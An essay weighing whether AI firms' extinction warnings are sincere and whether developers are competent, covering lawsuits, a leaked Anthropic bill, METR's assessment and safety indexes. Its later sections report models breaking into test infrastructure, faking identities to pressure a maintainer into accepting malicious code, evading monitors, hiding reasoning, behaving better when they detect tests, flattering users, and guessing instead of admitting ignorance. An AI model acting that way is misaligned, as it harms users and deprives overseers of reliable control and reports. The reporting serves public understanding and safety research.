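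The signatures are weaker evidence of fear than they look, though. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed, but later wrote on his blog that he didn't think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He thought it deserved to be taken as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war, which is a milder claim. Bender and Hanna also point out that some academics who work on AI risk raise money for that work.

The fear of dangerous AI is also older than the AI companies. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect thinking machines to take control at some stage. Musk compared AI to "summoning the demon" in October 2014, and Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence in February 2015. The two helped found OpenAI that December, so a suspicious reader could take their remarks as preparation for a business, but that explanation cannot apply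 to Turing.

More recent evidence comes from people who left AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, according to Hajdari (2026). He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were racing to build self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reports that he denied his fears were a "marketing stunt". People who leave start-ups often keep some shares, so resigning doesn't always end a financial interest. But publicly accusing a company of acting irresponsibly is unlikely to raise the value of its shares.

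Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on keeping AI under control, then publicly backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people read this as either a terrible gaffe or calculated fear marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from going public at a possible valuation of $2 trillion.

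Hubinger's post was more plausibly a gaffe than marketing. A company that used fear to sell would want people to think that AI is dangerous in other hands and safe in its own. Anthropic has long presented itself as the responsible developer, which fits the marketing theory, but Hubinger admitted that Anthropic couldn't promise safety either.

Some of the industry's opponents also worry that AI is dangerous. Matthew Butterick, a lawyer who represents plaintiffs in eight copyright cases over AI, has no reason to make the companies look impressive. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026) says that AI systems are already hacking their way out of containment, and that his 2024 prediction of a catastrophe caused by systems that don't do what people intend is "ripening". He rejects science-fiction scenarios of malignant machines and doubts that an AI will design a supervirus.

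In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport offers another explanation for the companies' behaviour. He writes that language-model agents can't become superintelligent on their own, but that the least supervised ones can still do great harm. He thinks, though he gives no figures, that the companies could stop developing those agents with almost no effect on projected revenue, and guesses that they continue because they believe in a kind of technological salvation. If he is right, the warnings are sincere but the people who issue them are badly mistaken.

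Williams notes that AI pioneers and people with good forecasting records also take the prospect of imminent superintelligence seriously, so the idea doesn't come only from companies. Sincere experts can still be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists.

Eye magazine quotes Bender and Hanna as saying that people who cared about humanity's future would be working as hard as possible for political action on carbon emissions. This is a poor test of an individual's sincerity, since someone who expects an AI disaster within ten years has good reason to work on that first. It is a fairer test of AI companies, because their data centres add to emissions.

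### Warnings that ended up in court

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay that called for the whole industry to slow down. Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed in public the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the United States. They argue that rivals who agree to improve their products more slowly are cheating their customers (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They don't object to a company slowing down by itself.

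Amodei called for the slowdown even though he had anticipated this problem. In the essay, he asked the government for a "narrow waiver" from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that the companies could hold certain conversations about safety. His call for a slowdown also annoyed President Trump, who described efforts to limit AI as part of a conspiracy and asked why the industry's leaders wanted regulation that could drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Gary Marcus called for a boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products.

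However, a slowdown could benefit the companies. If they all agreed to wait before training new models, each could earn money from its existing ones for longer. Senator Josh Hawley was thinking of this kind of agreement when he told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies from antitrust law. A company's call for everyone to slow down is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a decision to slow down on its own.

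The second lawsuit is harder to reconcile with the view that these warnings are clever marketing. On 12 November four nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to halt the development of frontier models by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own warnings against them. It quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". The plaintiffs then write that, "unfortunately", the defendants "are not wrong" in such statements.

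Most of those warnings are years old, so the people who made them can't have taken a 2026 lawsuit into account. Advertisements can also backfire. The suit therefore doesn't prove that the speakers expected their warnings to be expensive, but it does show that warnings can be, which the second step of the marketing argument leaves out.

The complaint also quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus, amended on 10 November, that an AI catastrophe might do more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. This is weak evidence for either side. The warning isn't advertising, but companies list everything that might go wrong in a prospectus because investors can sue over a risk that was left out.

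### GPT-2

OpenAI's most famous warning about one of its own models now looks like a false alarm. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), but withheld the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It published a version about a twelfth of the size, then larger ones over the following months. By August two recent graduates of Brown University had built their own copy of the full model. OpenAI released the original in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

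Researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was chasing headlines, and it got them. It also lost no customers by holding the model back, because it had nothing on sale in 2019. Withholding the model would have been a good strategy for a company that wanted to look both powerful and responsible.

On the other hand, OpenAI called the decision an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It wanted researchers to work out how to release dangerous models before such models existed, and practice is most useful when mistakes can do little harm. Even if the precaution was unnecessary, that doesn't prove OpenAI acted in bad faith. But people who remembered GPT-2 had good reason to be suspicious the next time a company said a model was too dangerous to release.

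### Project Glasswing

The next time came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would not put a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security holes. Instead, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to a group of large technology companies and organisations that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair the holes first. Anthropic said the model had already found thousands.

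Outsiders couldn't check the full total, because most of the vulnerabilities were still unfixed and publishing the details would have helped attackers, but the parts they did check were real. Later that month Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, reported that a single release of Firefox had fixed 271 vulnerabilities the model had found. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the model on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The model completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever completed it.

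Both results came with reservations. Mozilla hadn't seen any bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. The institute's simulated network had no defenders who might notice an intruder. The security company AISLE, which sells its own AI for finding bugs, showed small, freely available models some of the code from Anthropic's examples, and the models recognised many of the same flaws. Checking selected code is much easier than searching a whole program without knowing where to look, but the result suggests that Anthropic's model was less far ahead than the announcement implied.

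Glasswing was excellent publicity, and big companies that try a model may later buy it. But unlike OpenAI in 2019, Anthropic had paying customers who wanted its best model, so holding it back probably cost it revenue. The main difference from the 2019 case is that Anthropic's warning was largely accurate.

By the autumn, attackers were using AI on a large scale. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The centre, which does not sell AI models, said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

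Critics can fairly use this against the more dramatic warnings, because attacks that ordinary precautions stop don't require a new kind of defence. But old methods can do a lot of damage when attackers can repeat them with little effort. If a crude attack works on one target in a thousand, someone whose agents try 100,000 targets gets into about a hundred.

The report is also awkward for Anthropic, because the centre found attackers using cheap open models or illegally resold access. Keeping one company's best model off the market may have allowed time for repairs, but it can't have done much about attackers who were using other models.

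None of this tests the warnings about extinction. A steady risk that adds up to 10% over ten years is about 1% a year, so people will probably survive 2027 whether Hubinger's estimate or an estimate of zero is correct. The cyberattacks show that the companies were right about one danger, which is modest evidence that they are right about a much larger one that depends on machines that don't exist yet.

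### Anthropic's leaked bill

The evidence therefore counts against the claim that warnings are only advertising. Becker's claim that a warning can be sincere and still serve the industry is much harder to dismiss. In 2015 Altman followed his remark about the end of the world by saying that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. A founder who expects someone to build superintelligence can easily conclude that he should be the one to do it. He may believe this completely, but it also lets him raise billions and keep going. Similarly, in the July 2026 statement, senior staff at several AI companies cited "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". That pressure is real, but it also gives each company a convenient reason to wait for the others to slow down first.

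A company's proposals for new laws show more about its interests than its warnings do. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

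Safety advocates compared Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) lists the differences. Under Anthropic's draft, outside evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves. The draft requires the court to consider the harm a ban would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving a dangerous model on sale. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Hashim credits the draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape.

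The usual accusation, which LeCun made, is that big companies want strict rules to keep out small ones, but this draft bill is lenient. Companies could pay self-certified evaluators, who would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding checks, and such checks would do little to keep out newcomers. California's SB 53, a state law that the draft would override, also does little to keep out start-ups, because its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

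But the draft would have protected its author, Anthropic, from being told to stop. That is a benefit to Anthropic even if every other frontier developer would share it. The draft is also hard to reconcile with the company's warnings. Hashim points out that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks AI might fully take over its own improvement in 2027. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards as models changed, so only Congress could have tightened the rules. Someone who expected such rapid change would surely want a law that officials could update.

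Anthropic at first defended the draft, and a spokesperson quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) called its contents "sensible policies". Within days Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. In his account, congressional staff had asked what Anthropic's existing proposals would look like as a bill, and the draft left out things the company wanted, partly because the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new. Mowshowitz (2026), who quotes Cimino in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that people who circulate a bill are telling Congress what they are asking for.

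凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) reports that Amodei went further in December, admitting that the section on state laws was too broad and that Anthropic should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill. He denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He said it had sought the toughest rules that were politically possible, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had attacked it for this. He promised to support compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with the same access as employees, a waiting period before AI systems improve their successors, and powers to delay or block a dangerous release. He said federal rules should mainly set a minimum that states can exceed.

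This list is much tougher than the leaked draft, and Amodei produced it after two months of criticism. He says it will soon be clear that Anthropic means it. He also expects a busy few months for AI legislation, so the company will have plenty of chances to support a bill that would let a government stop one of Anthropic's models.

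## Are AI developers competent?

Evan Hubinger admitted that Anthropic had no plan for controlling superintelligence about two months before his colleague Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. The company is obviously good at something. Critics who say that AI developers don't know what they are doing can mean at least four things:

1. Developers make better models only by spending more. Marcus comes close to this when he argues that every company uses similar methods on similar data, so nobody keeps a lead.
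2. They don't understand why their models work. The researcher Ali Rahimi made this charge in 2017, against his own field.
3. They can't run a dependable product. Zitron and Marcus both say this.
4. They can't keep their systems safe and secure. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, makes this charge, and so do some of the companies' own staff.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

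METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the closest look outsiders have had at how fast a developer is improving its models. Over eleven weeks, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed some fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

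METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could easily be nearer 1.3 or 3. Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence, so outsiders can debate little beyond the benchmark chart.

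METR is confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, because Anthropic's researchers now use AI for much of their work. Computing power could still explain a good deal of the progress, since it was growing before October 2025 and has kept growing, though according to METR no faster than before.

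Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much better the research itself would have to be. (She works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.) She treats a model's capability as training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods, so their growth rates add up:

growth in capability = growth in compute + growth from better methods

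Suppose compute used to contribute one unit of growth a year and better methods two. For the total to double from three to six while compute stays at one, methods have to contribute five, or 2.5 times as much as before. If the two used to contribute equally, methods have to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If compute for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so tripling the rate of progress takes nine times the labour.

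Cotra estimates that labour would need to increase four to nine times, and perhaps ten times by now because researchers make the easy discoveries first. Anthropic's staff informally report an increase of about twelve times. Their reports are weak evidence, since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

There are other explanations for the speed-up. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic got the same boost from large-scale reasoning training a year later. In that case AI assistance would deserve less credit, but the gain would still have come from better methods.

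A bigger model would be a different matter, because a company can buy one. In the spring, Benjamin Todd inferred in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Mythos was probably about five times as large as its predecessor, because it cost about five times as much to use. At the time, he thought the larger size was one of the two most likely reasons for Anthropic's jump. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a one-off jump with Mythos fits well only if progress also speeds up afterwards, to 1.63 times the earlier rate. Size alone therefore doesn't explain the scores, though it may account for part of the 1.9.

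### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure of its progress. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict the next token in a sample of the company's own code that it kept out of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes the measure as a shared standard for companies that want to agree on a safe pace.

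The measure is log-perplexity, also known as the loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to calculate it. Given "I really like", the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, including "chocolate". The tester looks up the probability of the token that really came next, takes its natural logarithm, and repeats this through the whole text:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

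Here N is the number of tokens and each p is the probability the model gave to the correct one. A lower loss is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models OpenAI listed, leaving out an unreleased one on the same chart. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The typical probability a model gave to the correct token was rising by about 2% a year and is now rising by about 17%.

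This counts against the view that the method no longer yields much improvement. Under the usual scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to computing power, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should produce a slowdown. But the loss could also fall faster because OpenAI suddenly spent much more on compute. Raschka wishes the chart showed how much compute each model used, and without that information readers can't tell whether skill or spending lowered the loss.

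The measurements have weaknesses too. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits the sample is small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may affect the comparison. The loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and the far more capable GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Nearly all of that improvement in capability came from later stages of training, which this measure leaves out.

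### Can money explain the difference between companies?

Money and computing power don't fully explain which companies have the best models. Epoch AI lists nine models that set records on its Epoch Capabilities Index between March 2025 and March 2026, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro, and all nine came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Meta had more than enough money to compete, but its Llama 4 is best remembered for a leaderboard entry that used a version of the model users couldn't download.

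Elon Musk's xAI is another good test, since it built one of the largest AI computing centres in the world. On 10 November 2026 Musk said that its unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*. This is believable because it went against his commercial interest. He also predicted that Grok 5 would pass Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but his forecasts are often too optimistic.

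Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was the better model. OpenAI had put more of its effort into reasoning training, which gave larger gains for the money at that point. Epoch didn't expect the saving to last, because reasoning training was growing so fast that it would soon take up much of the budget. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* adds that even the richest companies have to wait for builders to finish their data centres.

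So compute seems to be necessary but not sufficient. No developer without access to billions of dollars' worth of chips has a model at the top of the index, and several developers with that access don't either. The difference between those companies presumably comes from research and engineering, though outsiders can't see which decisions mattered. Marcus may still be right that no lead lasts. But competent companies that copy one another quickly would also keep losing their leads, so short leads are better evidence about the companies' business than about their skill.

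### Alchemy

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi of Google and Benjamin Recht of Berkeley won an award at the field's main conference for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that "machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains that he was objecting to researchers' growing reliance on tricks that nobody understood but that worked well in practice, as some of the alchemists' discoveries did.

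One of Rahimi's examples was batch normalization, a way of rescaling the numbers inside a network while it trains. Researchers used it widely and said that it worked by reducing "internal covariate shift". Rahimi objected that they had no good evidence for this. The next year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested the explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* and found that it had little to do with the technique's success.

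Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, took offence. He replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that inventions have nearly always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He thought that insisting on theory would mean giving up methods that work, and compared this to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. The history of AI since 2017 supports him, because people who had waited for a theory would have missed all of it. But early steam boilers often exploded, and engineers who build something useful without understanding it have more trouble predicting when it will fail.

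Some of the field's apparent progress may also have been an illusion. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock et al., 2020) reviewed 81 papers on pruning, which means shrinking a neural network by deleting the parts that matter least. The papers tested their methods on so many different networks and datasets that Blalock and colleagues couldn't tell which method was best or how much the field had advanced over three decades. About a quarter of the papers didn't compare their method with any other pruning method. JPT's *Eye-Catching Advances in Some AI Fields Are Not Real* reports Davis Blalock's conclusion that some of the gains claimed in such work may not exist.

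That is a serious criticism of how researchers published in the 2010s, but it is weak against the companies today, because the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-6.2 Astra is too large for inconsistent datasets to explain.

### What developers can predict and what they can't explain

Unlike alchemists, AI developers can forecast one important result, a model's final loss. Before OpenAI finished training GPT-4, it accurately predicted the model's final loss from smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Companies rely on such forecasts when deciding whether to spend large sums on a single training run.

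Developers can't tell from the loss what a model will be able to do. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked of OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. That is a little strong, because forecasters had some success predicting benchmark scores a year ahead. But they extended trends in the scores, without any theory of how a given loss produces a given skill.

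Training can also have effects that no developer expected. Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. They found by accident that the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans.

The companies admit most of this. Pachocki describes pretraining as a simple process that is "less interpretable" than ordinary software design. Amodei went further in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, writing that people are right to be alarmed that developers don't understand how their own creations work. He said that when a model summarises a financial document, nobody can say precisely why it used one word rather than another.

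Researchers have made some progress on this. In 2025 Anthropic traced how a small Claude model adds 36 and 59. One part of the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method children learn at school, carrying the one. This discovery is worrying for anyone who relies on a model's account of its own reasoning. But the technique gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

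Rahimi's charge is therefore still largely true. The one big exception is that developers can predict how much a larger training run will improve a model's guesses about text. They can't yet explain most individual answers or rule out serious unexpected problems. Doctors prescribed aspirin for over seventy years before anyone found out how it works, so being unable to explain something doesn't make someone incompetent. But it does mean that developers have to find problems by testing, and the quality of their tests limits their competence.

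### The flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, a problem its tests had failed to catch. Users posted examples of the model praising terrible business ideas and applauding a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

OpenAI's explanation, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, is unusually frank. The company had started to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like agreeable answers. The model did well in automatic tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. None of its launch checks tested for flattery, although its researchers had been discussing the problem for some time. OpenAI said it had made the wrong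 call and promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

xAI's failure was much uglier. On 8 July 2025 its chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" on X, where anyone could read it. xAI apologised and blamed a change to the software around the model, which had been live for 16 hours. The change added old instructions that told Grok, among other things, not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and led it to echo extremist posts by users. Two months earlier Grok had kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, and xAI had blamed an employee's unauthorised edit and promised stricter reviews.

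Both companies had the skill to prevent this. People at OpenAI noticed the problem, and xAI could have tested the new instructions on a few hundred hostile posts before switching them on. Shipping an update without checking it properly is a familiar kind of carelessness at software companies, but the consequences are larger here because so many people talk to the product and some take its advice.

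### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A more persistent fault is that models make up answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. The firm takes the questions that a model didn't get right and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) give these results:

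| Model | Developer | Share of such questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | OpenAI | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | Anthropic | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | Google | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% |

The firm calls this figure the "hallucination rate", which is easy to misunderstand, because 59% doesn't mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and gives wrong answers to 59% of the other 30, or about 18 questions. A second model answers 40 correctly and gives wrong answers to 11% of the other 60, or about 7. The second is safer for someone who can't check the answers, but it gives 30 fewer correct ones. The rate also doesn't show how often an overcautious model declines questions it could have answered correctly.

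OpenAI published a good explanation of the problem in September 2025. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai and colleagues) points out that most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's answer has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and abstaining earns none, so developers who train for high scores get models that guess. If benchmarks deducted half a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = −0.2 points, and the model would score higher by abstaining.

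More than a year later, OpenAI's best model still guesses more often than not. Google's results show that a frontier developer can do much better, so the 59% probably reflects OpenAI's priorities as much as the limits of the technology. Marcus correctly predicted in 2024 that the problem would outlast that year, but the spread from 4% to 59% is hard to reconcile with the idea that the problem is inherent in the technology and that developers can do little about it.

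### Grades for safety

For its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute has a panel of independent experts grade AI companies in six areas, such as risk assessment, current harms and governance. The panel bases its grades on what each company has published and its answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, got a D or a D−. No company got more than a D on "existential safety", which includes plans for controlling machines far more capable than people.

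Google DeepMind told Reuters that it would keep improving its safety work in step with its models' capabilities. xAI replied "Legacy media lies" in what looked like an automatic message.

The institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development, so it is unlikely to grade leniently. Its experts also grade mostly documents, so a company will get a poor grade if it doesn't publicise its careful safety work, and may get a decent one for an impressive policy it ignores. But the low grades for existential safety are consistent with what Hubinger said about his own employer.

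The Foundation Model Transparency Index is narrower. Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, including Kapoor and Bommasani, use it to check whether developers disclose 100 particular things, such as where their training data came from. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, which shows that extensive disclosure is possible, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. The fall in the average overstates how much more secretive companies became, because the 2025 edition had harder questions and added several companies, including xAI. The scores also don't measure how dangerous a model is, though secrecy mainly makes that harder for outsiders to determine.

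### Break-ins and leaks in 2026

Anthropic had two accidental leaks in March. Fortune reported that the company had left a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model it considered a serious security risk, where anyone could find it. Days later, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code. It blamed human error both times. Neither leak exposed a model itself, and any software company might make similar mistakes, but they were embarrassing because Anthropic was about to advise the world's largest technology companies on how to secure their software.

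In July an intruder got into OpenAI's research infrastructure during tests of how well models can hack. The intruder was evidently one of the models being tested, because OpenAI files its account of the incident, which dprkay links to, under "misalignment reports". METR has investigated how AI agents behaved and worked together in a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The programmer Simon Willison describes a more conventional security failure, in which a complicated chain of flaws let outside researchers take over ChatGPT accounts.

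Bot Mutiny reports two more cases. METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected the live system, though METR hasn't verified this. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure the real maintainer of a GitHub project into approving malicious code. The institute says it has found no evidence of real-world harm.

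A list of incidents like this is unfair to companies that look for problems in their own systems and report them. OpenAI let outsiders attack its monitoring system and published an account of the July break-in, and Anthropic disclosed what Mythos 5 had done. A developer that never invites outsiders to test its systems will have a shorter list. The incidents still happened, though, and several began when a model did something that the people in charge had failed to prevent.

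Sloppy safety analysis is harder to excuse. When METR rejected the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, one of its complaints was that a survey of Anthropic's staff was too small and too crudely worded to provide much evidence about risk. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence.

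The August report had a different fault. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version with the private one that METR read. The public version said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just under two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied 1.97. The public wording is accurate for 1.97, but it doesn't tell readers how close the figure was to two, which matters because Anthropic's own safety policy attaches consequences to reaching two.

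### Models that are harder to watch

Developers watch for bad behaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that this method is getting less reliable. Newer models more often solve hard problems without any visible reasoning, and they are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. When the institute told models to break out of weak simulated enclosures, recent ones more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions. The institute concluded that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

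A related problem is that a model that recognises a test of its behaviour may behave better in the test than it does at work. METR ran AI investigators through 19 tests of whether models behave well and 36 tests of what they can do, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because something in the test looks fake. In its first Frontier Risk Report, METR also concluded that agents in use inside the leading companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge.

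Part of the cause, according to OpenAI's own researchers, is that a model's ability to reason without writing anything down closely tracks improvements in pretraining (Wang et al., 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). The falling loss that Pachocki published in November is therefore evidence that OpenAI is good at building models, but also that it is becoming less able to monitor them.

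### Skilled builders with weak safeguards

The four charges are separate, though people often treat them as one. A company that lets its chatbot praise Hitler isn't necessarily faking its benchmark scores. Weak safeguards matter most at a company whose models work. A developer that was bad at everything would be fairly harmless, because its models would fail, its customers would leave, and its investors would lose their money.

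Suppose a monitor misses one harmful action in a thousand, and a company's agents attempt a hundred such actions a year. One will get through about every ten years. If the company halves the monitor's miss rate, but its agents become so useful that customers run a hundred times as many of them, about five harmful actions will get through every year. The company has become better at safety by one reasonable measure, but fifty times as many harmful actions now reach the public.

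The two charges also call for different responses. Someone who thinks developers can't build anything useful should sell any shares in their companies and can otherwise ignore them. Someone who thinks they build well but safeguard badly should want audits, security rules and perhaps a slower pace, and should want them more after each success. The Riemann proof therefore answers the first charge well but doesn't address the fourth. For the same reason, neither Anthropic's revenue nor a critic's screenshot of a silly mistake can settle the matter.

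Some of these failures are also worse than incompetence, because the company knew how to do better. When one developer has solved a problem, its rivals usually could too. Google has shown that a model can guess less, and IBM has shown that a company can disclose more. Anthropic could have counted its survey answers correctly without new research. It could also have let METR carry out a planned check on how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, instead of dropping the check halfway through the assessment. But no company has a method that others could copy for controlling a machine much more capable than people.
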